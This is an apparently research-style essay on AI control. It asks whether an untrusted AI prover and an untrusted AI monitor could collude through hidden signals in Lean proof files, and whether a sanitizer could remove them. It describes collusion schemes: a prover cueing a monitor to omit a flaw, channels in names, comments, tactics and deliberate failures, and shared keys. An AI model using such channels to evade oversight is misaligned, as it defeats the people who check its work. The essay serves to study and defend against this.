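# Hidden signals in machine-checked proofs: could an untrusted prover and an untrusted monitor collude, and can rewriting the proof stop them?

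## Why a machine-checked proof still goes to a monitor

A proof assistant is a program in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a machine can check every step. Much of the current work with AI uses Lean. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, has developed it since 2023, according to Lean FRO's *About* page. Mathematicians use Lean to check theorems, and engineers use it to prove that software meets a specification, a precise statement of what the software must do on every input. People used to write these proofs by hand, with great effort. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, nobody needs to write Lean code any more because an AI can generate it, and when Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the news "hardly caused a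 stir".

Suppose an electricity company asks an AI system, the prover, for software to control a large battery on the grid. The company wants a guarantee that the battery's charge will stay between two limits whatever the demand. The prover writes the control program, a mathematical description of the battery, a formal statement of the guarantee and a proof. Everything it hands over, including definitions, lemmas and comments, is called the artifact. Lean accepts the proof. Before the company installs the program, a second AI system, the monitor, reads the whole artifact and reports any problem it finds.

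A prover can write the same proof in many valid ways, and its choice could carry a message to the monitor that the company would not notice, such as a request to ignore a flaw. Rewriting the proof before the monitor sees it might prevent this. But if a machine has already checked every step, it is not obvious why a monitor is needed at all.

### The hope that checking needs no trust

The battery controller is a small instance of a scheme that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes for AI systems in general. Testers can miss dangerous behavior, and a system that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. The scheme therefore calls for a quantitative safety guarantee, which rests on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are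 acceptable. The verifier supplies evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The strongest evidence is a formal proof that covers all inputs, but the scheme also allows weaker kinds, such as a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

In the battery example, the equations for the charge are the world model, the two limits are the specification, and Lean does the verifier's checking. The paper's definition also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. No proof checker can enforce either requirement. If the equations leave out overheating, a valid proof can't show that the real battery won't overheat.

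Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that it does not matter who writes a formal proof, which is why formal proof is so attractive here. Finding a proof means searching a space of symbol strings that grows exponentially with the permitted length, but checking a candidate takes little computation. They cite the checker for Metamath, another proof system, which is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. However capable an AI system becomes, it cannot prove a falsehood, so people can check its safety proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them". The idea extends proof-carrying code, George Necula's 1998 proposal that a program should travel with a proof of its own compliance.

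Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code, and generating the proof. They want humans to write the specification, with help from AI. An AI system that helps write the specification influences the one part of the artifact that the proof does not check.

Much of the program has survived into 2026, but its aim has changed. The British research agency ARIA funds a version of it under the name Safeguarded AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained that the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the work because he expected general frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities soon anyway. Ammann, who now directs the program, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million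 moved from model training to tools. Under the original plan, the hope was for agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through mathematically verified "gatekeepers". Ammann thinks timely international consensus on that is less likely and aims instead for societal resilience, starting with cybersecurity. As before, fleets of AI agents do the hard work of searching, and a small trusted checker goes over the results.

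Outside ARIA, Lean FRO (2026) describes a project with Signal and Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean, using AI among other tools. The prover in the battery example is invented, but people are now building systems that would do the same job.

### From the script to the kernel's verdict

How far such a checker can replace trust depends on what exactly it checks. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

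```lean
theorem one_and_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by
  decide
```

The first line names the theorem and states it. The word `by` introduces a tactic script, a list of commands that Lean uses to build a proof. The script here has one command, `decide`, on the second line. It looks for a procedure that can settle statements of this kind, runs it, and, if the answer is yes, turns that result into a proof.

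Lean processes these lines in stages, which the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* sets out. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Lean then expands macros, which are shorthand for more basic syntax, and carries out elaboration, the step that turns source text and tactics into a fully explicit proof. In the example the elaborator has to work out that the numerals stand for natural numbers, what the plus sign means for natural numbers, and which decision procedure applies. It also runs the tactic. (In practice Lean interleaves these stages, one command at a time.)

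Elaboration turns the script into a proof term, which is an explicit formal object. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), which presents an independent checker for Lean, gives a slightly simplified grammar for these terms with only six kinds of expression: variables, universes (types whose members are themselves types), references to constants, function applications, function definitions, and the "for all" construction. A statement in Lean is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a given term has a given type.

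The kernel, a small trusted program, does this last job. It runs no tactics and fills no gaps. If a bug made `decide` produce nonsense, the kernel would reject the term, and the user would lose some time but would not believe a falsehood. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, following the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, calls this property the de Bruijn criterion and explains that a reader can ignore bugs in the search for a proof, however complicated, and rely on the small checker applied to its result. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) put an AI prover in the same position as a tactic or a person, with "a small trusted checker facing potentially untrusted search". Because the kernel is small, other people can write their own, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself.

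Replacing `decide` with `rfl`, which proves an equation by computing both sides, changes the proof term. The `decide` term relies on the positive result of a decision procedure, while the `rfl` term relies on the rule that everything equals itself. The kernel accepts both, and it would accept them under any other unused theorem name. A feature that the prover can vary while the proof stays valid is called a free choice. These two lines about one plus one contain two free choices, the theorem's name and the proof method, and a proof about a battery controller would contain many more.

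### What the kernel leaves unchecked

The kernel checks that a term proves a statement from given definitions and axioms. That is usually enough for an honest mathematician working with a familiar library. In *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the Lean Language Reference, the Lean developers distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. As a precaution, they class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, though this is not a finding about any particular model. The ordinary check mark in the editor therefore falls short of what they recommend for the battery company.

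The largest gap is that the kernel cannot check whether the artifact proves what the company wanted. A proof can be valid even if the artifact's model of the battery assumes a charge sensor that never fails, or if the theorem applies only under a condition on demand that no real day meets. In the second case, the proof is valid for a trivial reason, because any conclusion follows from a condition that is never true.

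A program with a correctness proof can still have bugs, even when nobody has acted in bad faith. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes two bugs found while testing lean-zip, a compression program proved correct in Lean. One of the program's main theorems is that compressing any input smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. The author had a Claude agent attack the program over a weekend with fuzzing tools, which feed a program masses of unusual input and watch for failures. More than 105 million runs exposed the two bugs, neither covered by the proofs. One was a denial-of-service weakness that no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's C++ runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on. The theorem applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it doesn't cover a file that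 an attacker has put together by hand.

Axioms are a smaller gap and easier to close. A Lean proof may rest on three standard axioms, which the developers regard as benign, but a file can also declare new ones. The placeholder `sorry`, which marks a proof as unfinished, also becomes an axiom, and the editor still shows a check mark beside a theorem that depends on an unfinished lemma elsewhere. One command lists every axiom behind a theorem, so a short automated test can catch most of these problems. An exception is proof by native evaluation, where Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. The list of axioms shows when a proof has used this method, but according to the Lean Language Reference, external checkers cannot verify such a proof because they have no access to the compiler.

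The code that runs before the kernel checks a term is a more awkward problem. Lean lets users define their own syntax and tactics, and elaboration executes that code with access to files and the rest of the machine. Building a file from a determined attacker can therefore compromise the computer and make any further checks on it unreliable. For high-risk cases, the developers recommend Comparator, a tool that builds the proof in an isolated environment and compares the result with a trusted copy of the statement. The parts around the kernel can also fail without compromising the computer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its check marks next to a nonsensical proof. The cause was a flaw in a text-handling function, present in every stable version up to that one, rather than unsoundness in the kernel.

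Finally, the kernel itself can be wrong. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug (a bug that lets a false statement through) in the kernel of Lean 3 during its entire release history. For Lean 4 the developers extended the kernel, partly for speed, and some bugs crept in. In the summer of 2026 several came to light within five weeks, and AI systems had a hand in finding them:

- On July 22 the developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It required malicious code in the same process as the kernel, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), and Comparator was safe from it.
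- On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The developers' account, which skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length, dates the report of the underlying bug to July 28 and the fix to one hour later. This bug worked even through Comparator. As the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes, the independent Rust kernel nanoda did not share it, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda.
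- On August 21 a further release closed more holes. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported one of them using the company's internal models, and nanoda had accepted a bogus proof based on another, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

All of these bugs now have fixes, and the people who found them made them public. Finding so many so quickly may mean that few remain, or that capable models have only begun to look. A second kernel lowers the risk of accepting a bogus proof but doesn't remove it, because in July and again in August a single bogus proof could get past two kernels.

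### The monitor and the ways it could fail

Tools can handle the axioms almost entirely, the code that runs during the build to a large extent, and kernel bugs in part. But no tool can check whether the formal statement matches what the company intended, because that intention was never formalized, so somebody has to read the artifact.

For some artifacts, that reader could be a person, and the reading might take an hour. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, on the website noze, discusses a 2026 release of machine-checked mathematics. An accompanying file lists twelve main statements, so anyone who wants to check the translation into Lean can read those instead of 249 pages. The file also describes the work as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI had read it before peer review began. Ammann expects that as proof search grows, trust will likewise concentrate in the specifications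 and the assumptions around them, and she wants better tools for people to audit both.

This is a serious argument against having a monitor read proofs at all. If a trusted person wrote the statement, the definitions come from a library that many people have studied, and several kernels accept the proof, a monitor adds little by reading the script. Fermat's Last Theorem nearly meets these conditions. The battery controller is far from meeting them, because its program, its world model and most of its definitions are new and the prover wrote them. The case for a monitor is stronger when more of the artifact has not been written or read by any trusted person.

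A proof also gets harder to audit as it gets longer. In the essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two formal-methods specialists, identified as Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether an AI-generated proof that passes Comparator will fool expert readers for at least 48 hours within the next year. Thomas bet that it won't, but he still worries about volume, because people can audit a small piece of Lean code well, while language models can produce a hundred million lines. At that size, another AI system has to read the code first.

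There is some evidence that such a reader helps. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max reports that everyone who reviewed Kumar's false disproof, including Claude, could see that the proof was a cheat. But this was one proof, and Kumar had published it as a provocation. It doesn't show how an AI reviewer would do against a prover trying to get past it, let alone what would happen if the reviewer were willing to help the prover.

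An AI system is untrusted if its operators cannot rule out that it is working against them, so an untrusted system may in fact be well behaved. The prover is untrusted by assumption. The monitor is untrusted here too, because a reviewer that can follow a very capable prover probably has to be about as capable itself. The operators then have the same doubts about both systems, especially if both are copies of the same model.

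Collusion means the two systems coordinate against the wishes of their operators. In the battery case, the monitor would detect that the sensor assumption is unrealistic but leave this out of its report. A monitor that never reported problems would soon fail a test with planted errors, but one that withheld them only on a cue from the prover might pass. The prover would most naturally put this cue in the artifact, since the monitor has to read it.

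Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an outsider does not suspect there is a message. Encryption hides a message's content but not its existence, and a block of scrambled text in a comment would catch the company's attention at once. Here, a hidden signal means information that the free choices in an artifact carry and that an outside reader does not recognize as a message. The kernel offers no protection against hidden signals because it accepts every valid choice. Protection would have to come from a sanitizer, a trusted program that sits between the prover and the monitor and rewrites the artifact to remove free choices.

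A hidden signal cannot make an invalid proof valid, and a sound kernel will reject a false theorem even if the monitor colludes with the prover. But collusion can undermine the work the kernel doesn't do, which is judging the theorem's meaning and assumptions and looking for signs that someone has tricked the checker itself. For the battery company, that work includes checking that the theorem is about its battery.

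Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a prover tries to hide signals in proof scripts or a sanitizer tries to remove them. The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from the mathematical theory of steganography, the way proof assistants treat scripts and terms, and measurements of language models that hide information in other media. It is uncertain how well those measurements carry over to Lean.

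## When hidden messages are possible and when they are not

### Two prisoners and a warden

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. Alice and Bob are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will put them both in solitary confinement if he finds a code. They therefore have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

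In the battery example, the prover is Alice, the monitor is Bob and the artifact is the letter. The overseer, meaning whoever runs both systems, is the warden. Here that is the electricity company. The match isn't perfect, because Alice and Bob need room for an escape plan, whereas a single bit might be enough for the prover, since the monitor only has to learn whether to leave something out of its report. The letters also go mostly one way, from prover to monitor.

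*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the problem of hidden messages to systems for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. A transmitter sends encrypted messages over a channel that a host controls, and the host can decrypt each one to confirm that it contains only what the parties agreed on. If two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same message, the host will correctly approve either one, since the message itself hides nothing. But a receiver who knows the arrangement learns one bit from which ciphertext the transmitter chose. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. The host's test resembles the check by Lean's kernel, which accepts any valid proof of a statement.

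Simmons found much more room for hidden messages in digital signatures, which show that a message comes from its claimed sender. In two signature schemes of the time, a signed message took about three times as many bits as the message alone. One third of those bits carried the message and another third provided the authentication. The remaining third was spare, because each message had an enormous number of valid signatures and the signer could pick any of them. A signer who shared a secret with the receiver could use the spare third to send a hidden message as long as the open one, and the signature would still pass verification.

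### Why reading the artifact is not enough

A passive warden only reads the letters, like an overseer who searches artifacts for suspicious patterns. An active warden also changes them, like an overseer who puts a sanitizer between prover and monitor.

For a long time, researchers argued informally about which hiding methods a passive warden would notice. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) replaced these arguments with a definition and a proof. In its definition, the warden may first collect as many ordinary messages as it likes. It must then tell whether a sender is hiding messages or writing normally, and it may even choose the texts to be hidden. The hiding method is secure if no warden with realistic computing power does noticeably better than random guessing.

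Hopper and colleagues proved that secure methods exist under four assumptions:

- Ordinary messages vary enough. The paper divides communication into blocks and requires each block to have a min-entropy above one bit. Min-entropy is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the likeliest next block, so no block may have a probability of one half or more, given everything sent before it.
- Alice and Bob share a secret key.
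- Alice can generate ordinary messages at will, including many independent continuations of the same conversation.
- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, and much of modern cryptography already depends on them.

The sender in their scheme chooses only among messages it could have sent anyway, and the key determines what each choice means. The choices look random to anyone without the key. Even in the worst case, the scheme carries about one hidden bit for every two blocks.

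The proof turns any successful warden into a program that can distinguish pseudorandom numbers from truly random ones, which should be infeasible if one-way functions exist. Conversely, a secure hiding method would itself provide a one-way function. A warden that works in every case could therefore exist only if much of cryptography were insecure.

Hopper and colleagues call the third assumption the weakest point of all their constructions. A person can't write fifty independent versions of the same letter, and a real warden could exploit that. A language model comes closer to meeting this assumption because it can produce many continuations of the same text. But the prover would have to generate and compare candidates itself, without the overseer noticing. The theorem guarantees that a method exists, but it doesn't show that any particular AI system could find it or carry it out.

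In another respect, a real overseer is worse off than the warden in the theorem, who knows exactly what ordinary messages look like. The overseer has only the prover's own proofs to learn from, and those may have contained hidden signals from the start. Proofs by other systems are a poor substitute, because they may differ only in style. Inspection can still catch a prover that hides its signals clumsily, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that the proofs contain no signals.

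*Public-Key Steganography*, by von Ahn and Hopper, shows that two parties can communicate undetectably even if they have never exchanged a secret. Preventing the two systems from sharing a key would therefore rule out the scheme above, but not all hidden messages. The sender can use the receiver's public key, which need not be secret, or agree on a key with the receiver through messages that look ordinary. Both methods depend on somewhat stronger cryptographic assumptions than the scheme above. Agreeing on a key takes messages in both directions, so an overseer could make it harder by never letting the prover see the monitor's reports. However, if the two systems are copies of one model, they may already have enough in common to serve as a key.

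### How much a warden has to change

Passive wardens therefore fail when the letters vary enough and the prisoners are capable enough. Active wardens have a longer history. During the Second World War, postal censors crossed out suspicious strings of digits and sometimes deleted harmless sentences at random. According to one story, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had kept the meaning, but the recipient apparently needed the exact word.

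A little rewording of this kind is not guaranteed to remove hidden messages. Hopper and colleagues also proved that hidden messages can survive a warden who may alter messages only within limits, for instance by changing at most one percent of the bits. This holds if each altered message remains recognizably tied to its original, meaning that an unrelated message would rarely fit the altered version equally well. They regard their general construction for doing this as impractical. A sanitizer that renames every lemma but leaves the rest of a long proof alone is a limited warden in this sense.

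The paper limits the warden because an unlimited one could "replace all messages with a new draw from the channel distribution", and nothing hidden would get through. In a prison, this would also destroy the letters' legitimate content. But if the overseer wants to know that a given theorem is true, any valid proof of it will do, so the overseer can discard far more of the prover's text than a prison warden could and still keep what it needs.

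### A bound on the hidden message

We can use information theory to calculate how much must be removed from the proof. Let S be the public problem, which is everything the overseer fixes before the prover starts, such as the statement and the library. Let A be the artifact the prover hands over, and let M be the message it tries to hide. All three are random variables because the overseer cannot predict them.

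The conditional entropy H(A|S) measures, in bits, how uncertain the artifact A is to someone who knows the problem S. It is the average of log₂(1/P(A|S)), where P(A|S) is the probability of the artifact given the problem. The entropy is zero if S allows only one artifact, and three bits if it allows eight equally likely ones.

The conditional mutual information I(M;A|S) measures how much the artifact reveals about the message to someone who knows the problem:

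I(M;A|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|M,S)

The last term is the uncertainty about the artifact that remains once the message is known as well. It cannot be negative, and so

I(M;A|S) ≤ H(A|S)

An artifact can't carry more hidden information than H(A|S), which measures the prover's freedom in writing it. A secret key K doesn't raise this limit. A well-hidden message reveals nothing to a reader without the key, so the relevant quantity is what the monitor learns with the key, I(M;A|S,K). By the same argument, this is at most H(A|S,K), which is at most H(A|S) because knowing the key can't increase the uncertainty about the artifact.

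Suppose a prover can prove that one plus one equals two only with `decide` or `rfl`. If it uses each half the time, the entropy H(A|S) is one bit. If it normally uses `rfl` nine times out of ten, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and it must keep to those proportions to avoid detection. A prover that doesn't need to avoid detection could use both equally often and get the full bit. With N valid artifacts, the limit is log₂ N bits, and N is enormous for an actual proof file.

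The sanitizer can give the monitor another text, B, in place of A. If the sanitizer uses only the artifact, the problem and its own random numbers, B cannot reveal more about M than A did. The overseer wants B to reveal nothing about M, and there are two ways to guarantee that.

One way to eliminate hidden information is to make B depend on S alone, so that every valid artifact for a given problem produces exactly the same output. H(B|S) is then zero, and by the bound so is the hidden information. The other way is to produce B afresh from S, using random choices that are independent of the artifact, the message and the key. H(B|S) can then be thousands of bits, so the bound does not help, but the hidden information is still zero because B does not depend on anything the prover did.

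Both conditions are strict. Suppose a sanitizer converts each proof into a standard form, but the theorem has four quite different proofs that remain distinct in that form. The output then depends on the prover's choice of proof as well as on S, and that choice can carry up to two bits. Likewise, a new proof is not independent of the original if whoever found it had seen the original's list of lemmas.

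Even a perfect replacement leaves the prover a way to signal if the overseer only produces it for artifacts that the kernel has accepted. The prover can choose whether to pass or fail by deliberately submitting a broken proof. The verdict V has two possible values, so H(V|S) is at most one bit per artifact. If the overseer drops any prover that fails more than five percent of the time, the limit falls to about 0.29 bits per artifact on average, or 29 bits over a hundred problems. The prover also gives up a finished task with each deliberate failure. Verdicts are poorly suited to sending a cue about the artifact under review, because the monitor only reviews proofs that have passed, and when nearly all proofs pass, a pass reveals very little. The prover could still use a series of failures to send a message about later work, unless the overseer hides failures from the monitor.

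### Allowing only one valid message

Cryptographers have built working versions of both remedies, though for protocols rather than proof scripts. The work on fixed messages began with the problem of playing poker over a network without a trusted dealer, which Lepinski, Micali and shelat consider in *Collusion-Free Protocols* (2005). Cryptography can deal the cards fairly, but two cheats can use the protocol's random-looking messages to tell each other their hands. Lepinski argues in his doctoral thesis, *Steganography and collusion in cryptographic protocols* (2006), that all protocols at the time had this weakness.

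Nobody can detect hidden messages where there is enough entropy, and secure protocols need entropy. Lepinski and colleagues get around this by splitting the game into two phases. In the first, the players generate all the randomness they will need and commit to it. Cheating players can exchange hidden messages in this phase, but nobody has any cards yet, so they can't tell each other anything they couldn't have said before the game. In the second phase, when play begins, the protocol is deterministic. Once a player has decided on a move, the honest players will accept exactly one message, and they abandon the game if they receive any other. The sender therefore can't choose the message, even though the other players can't predict it.

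The honest players must recognize the one correct message without seeing the sender's secrets, so the protocol uses a special kind of zero-knowledge proof. An ordinary zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why, but it needs random numbers, which would let the sender hide messages again. In the unique version, a statement with only one witness (a secret solution that makes it true) has only one acceptable proof.

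Players can still communicate through the moves the game requires. Two cheats can agree beforehand on what a particular bet will mean, for example, because bets are public. The result covers finite games in which all moves are public, including ordinary poker, where everyone sees which of their five cards the players exchange. If the others saw only how many cards a player had exchanged, no collusion-free version would be possible. The protocol does not cover winks, coughs or the timing of messages.

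The opening phase also needs physical sealed envelopes. If players communicate only by public announcement, the cheats can agree on a string of random numbers in advance and each run the same program on it. Each cheat can then work out everything the other would do, so the two can act as a single player. An envelope from an honest player gives one cheat a secret that the other can't reconstruct. The cheats' ability to coordinate through shared random numbers is a concern for anyone planning to use two copies of one model as prover and monitor, because the copies have much more in common from the start.

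Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, in *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (2022), manage without envelopes. Before the main exchange, each party publishes a single message that fixes its later random choices, a stage the paper calls pre-processing. The paper then defines freedom from steganography through a guessing game. The sender receives a random bit b and talks to the receiver under the eyes of an observer, who accepts or rejects the exchange. At the end the receiver guesses the bit. The protocol is free of steganography if, for every efficient sender and receiver,

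P(the observer accepts and the guess equals b) ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n grows. A receiver who hears nothing useful already guesses correctly half the time, so the definition allows practically no communication at all, not even one bit. It is only as useful as its observer, though. An observer who rejected every exchange would satisfy it, just as a sanitizer that blocked every proof would stop every signal. The paper therefore also requires the observer to accept honest parties.

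The protocol works because it has what the paper calls computationally unique transcripts. After pre-processing, no two efficient pairs of parties, acting separately, can produce different records of the exchange that the observer would accept for the same statement. The paper shows that this property is enough for statements with a single witness, provided the observer also can't be led to accept a false statement. In outline, if the receiver could tell from the exchange whether b was 0 or 1, the sender would have to produce different records in the two cases and the observer would have to accept both, which uniqueness rules out.

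The observer here succeeds as a passive warden, meaning it changes nothing. This does not contradict Hopper and colleagues' theorem, which requires ordinary messages to vary, because in this protocol they no longer do.

Two of the conditions are hard to meet for formal proofs. The first is that there is only one witness. With several, the sender can follow the rules using any of them and so choose among several valid records. Even one plus one equals two has more than one proof in Lean, so an overseer would have to impose uniqueness from outside. The second condition is that at least one of the two parties was honest during pre-processing. Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that if neither was, no such protocol exists, except for statements so easy that a fast randomized program could settle them without a proof. The battery company trusts neither system at any stage, so it would have to act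 as the honest party itself, perhaps by deciding on the required form of a proof before either system starts work.

### Replacing the message with a fresh one

When many messages are valid, an intermediary can replace a message with another valid one chosen at random. *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) developed this idea after Edward Snowden's disclosures about tampering with computer equipment. A reverse firewall protects a user from her own computer, which may leak her secrets through the messages it sends. It sits between the computer and the network and alters the messages that pass through, but it holds none of the user's secrets.

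The paper tests such a firewall with another guessing game. An adversary writes a corrupted program for the user's computer. The firewall then sits in front of either that program or an honest one, and the adversary has to tell from the traffic which program is running. If the adversary can't, the corrupted program hasn't revealed even its own presence.

The firewall relies on encryption schemes, such as ElGamal, that let anyone use fresh random numbers to turn an encrypted message into a new encryption of the same message without knowing the secret key. If the corrupted program chose its random numbers to carry a signal, the firewall's numbers erase the signal. If the program sends something that isn't properly encrypted, the firewall sends random values instead.

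Both remedies apply to digital signatures, where Simmons found so much room for hidden messages. According to *Subversion resilient signature schemes*, a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature resists every tampering attack that meets a basic condition for going unnoticed. If a message has many valid signatures and anyone can randomly turn one into another, a reverse firewall protects even against arbitrary tampering. Unique signatures are a special case of this, since a random choice from one possibility always gives the same result.

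Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also prove that any protocol can be given a firewall that stops a corrupted computer from leaking information to eavesdroppers, with at most one extra public message per party. The battery company needs a stronger guarantee, because the prover's text is addressed to the monitor, which makes the monitor a participant rather than an eavesdropper. The paper has firewalls that also stop leaks to other participants, but only for particular protocols.

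A computer that breaks off an exchange early could be sending a signal, so in the general construction the parties keep sending encrypted placeholders after a failure and report it only at the end. The model leaves out timing. According to the paper, a real firewall would have to deal with it, for example by forwarding each message after a fixed delay. An overseer could apply both ideas to proofs by hiding failed attempts from the monitor and releasing results to it on a schedule.

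The central operation is harder to carry over to Lean. ElGamal's structure lets a simple program replace the random part of a message without interpreting the rest, but Lean has no comparable operation that turns a proof into a randomly chosen different proof of the same theorem. Finding an independent proof may be as hard as the prover's original task.

There are also messages that no firewall can clean. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz give the example of a commitment scheme, in which a sender locks in a message and reveals it later. The scheme is meant to deliver something the sender chose, so a firewall that prevented the sender from communicating would also prevent the scheme from working. The battery company faces this problem with the control program. Any valid proof would do for a theorem fixed in advance, but the company asked for the program because it didn't have one, so the prover's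 choices in writing it are part of what the company wants delivered.

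## The free choices in a proof file and the bits they could carry

The entropy of an artifact limits how much the prover can hide in it. That entropy depends on which features the prover can vary and how predictably it varies them. For example, Lean's library already contains a proof, `List.reverse_reverse`, that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, but a prover could prove the same theorem in its own file in a great many ways.

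### Four layers of choice

The choices fall into four layers: surface text, script, structure and proof term. Surface text means comments, spacing, line breaks and names. These two proofs differ only there:

```lean
example : ∀ xs : List Nat, xs.reverse.reverse = xs := by
  intro xs
  simp

example : ∀ xs : List Nat, xs.reverse.reverse = xs := by
  -- Take any list.
  intro items
  simp
```

The word `example` states a theorem without naming it. The tactic `intro` names an arbitrary list, and `simp` simplifies the goal using facts marked for this purpose in the library. Neither the comment nor the list's name affects whether the proof is valid. Comments can hold the most hidden data, because the prover can make them any length. Other surface choices, such as line breaks and spacing, are easy to overlook. *IsaGraphLib* (2026), which presents verified graph algorithms in the proof assistant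 Isabelle, measures style partly by how often the keyword `by` starts a new line and whether authors write `proof-` or `proof -`.

The script layer covers which tactics the prover uses, which arguments it gives them, and the order of steps that don't depend on each other:

```lean
example (xs : List Nat) : xs.reverse.reverse = xs := by
  simp

example (xs : List Nat) : xs.reverse.reverse = xs := by
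  rw [List.reverse_reverse]
```

Here `simp` finds the library's theorem by itself, while `rw`, which rewrites the goal using an equation, needs the theorem's name.

A proof's structure consists of the helper lemmas the prover sets up and the premises (earlier results) it relies on. The next two proofs both show that reversing a list twice doesn't change its length.

```lean
example (xs : List Nat) : xs.reverse.reverse.length = xs.length := by
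  rw [List.reverse_reverse]

example (xs : List Nat) : xs.reverse.reverse.length = xs.length := by
  rw [List.length_reverse, List.length_reverse]
```

The first proof cancels the two reversals. The second instead twice uses the fact that one reversal doesn't change the length.

For harder theorems, the prover can choose between entirely different arguments. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five machine-checked proofs of the same formal statement, that no finite set contains exactly the prime numbers. Three are versions of Euclid's argument, of which one is direct, one proves a lemma first, and one uses finer steps. The fourth follows an argument by Goldbach from 1730, and the fifth is Furstenberg's 1955 topological proof.

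The last layer is the proof term, the explicit object that the kernel checks. A prover can also write a term directly, without tactics:

```lean
example (xs : List Nat) : xs.reverse.reverse = xs :=
  List.reverse_reverse xs

example (xs : List Nat) : xs.reverse.reverse = xs :=
  (List.reverse_reverse xs).symm.symm
```

The function `.symm` swaps the two sides of an equation, so applying it twice returns the original equation. This makes the term longer, and the kernel still accepts it. Most provers write scripts and leave the term to elaboration, but their choices of tactic and structure usually show up in the term too. In Nikolaou's small test kernel, the terms for the three versions of Euclid's argument have 74, 94 and 119 nodes, although a mathematician would call all three the same proof.

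### A proof with 43 bits of choice

To estimate how much these choices could hold in a short proof, suppose the prover defines its own list reversal and can't use the library's theorem. It proves two helper lemmas, neither of which depends on the other, and then the main result. The numbers of options below are invented for illustration. A name chosen from 64 equally likely ones carries six bits.

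| Choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the two helpers | 64 each | 12 |
| Six local names inside the proofs | 8 each | 18 |
| Order of the two helpers | 2 | 1 |
| Tactics for five steps | 4 each | 10 |
| How to divide the argument between the helpers and the main proof | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 2⁴³, about 8.8 trillion proofs | 43 |

Independent choices multiply the number of possible proofs, so their bits add. Names account for 30 of the 43 bits, though they contribute nothing to the mathematics. The table leaves out comments and spacing, which would add more bits. It also leaves out any choices in the program, its specification, and the timing of delivery.

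### Why the real figure is lower

The prover could use all 43 bits only if it picked among the 8.8 trillion proofs with equal probability. Anyone familiar with its ordinary work would notice, because authors habitually prefer some forms to others. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues rewrote existing program code into forms with the same meaning and scored the results with a language model. The original programmers had tended to choose the more familiar form, and people in an online experiment preferred it too.

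Suppose the prover normally takes the most familiar option nine times out of ten and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. A helper name then has an entropy of about 1.07 bits instead of 6, and a choice of tactic about 0.63 bits instead of 2. If the prover chooses this way in every row of the table, the total falls from 43 bits to about 11.

Measurements on real proofs support this. *On the Naturalness of Proofs* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Alipour, 2018) tested how well language models predict the next token, a word or symbol, in proofs from Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. The collection had 37,813 distinct tokens, so a uniformly random choice would carry about 15 bits. A simple model that used only the last few tokens needed an average of 3.52 bits per token. Models of that kind usually need six to eight bits per token for English text. The models tested are old and small, and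 a current one would probably predict the proofs even better.

*Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) looked only at tactics, in proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The relevant test used proofs that do not depend on the axiom of choice, in which 219 tactic names occur at least five times. If all were equally likely, each step would carry 7.8 bits. A model that predicted a hidden tactic from the others in the proof had about 3.6 bits of uncertainty left. But the model was given neither the theorem nor the tactics' arguments, so part of that uncertainty is about what the theorem requires, and the prover could not use that part to carry a signal.

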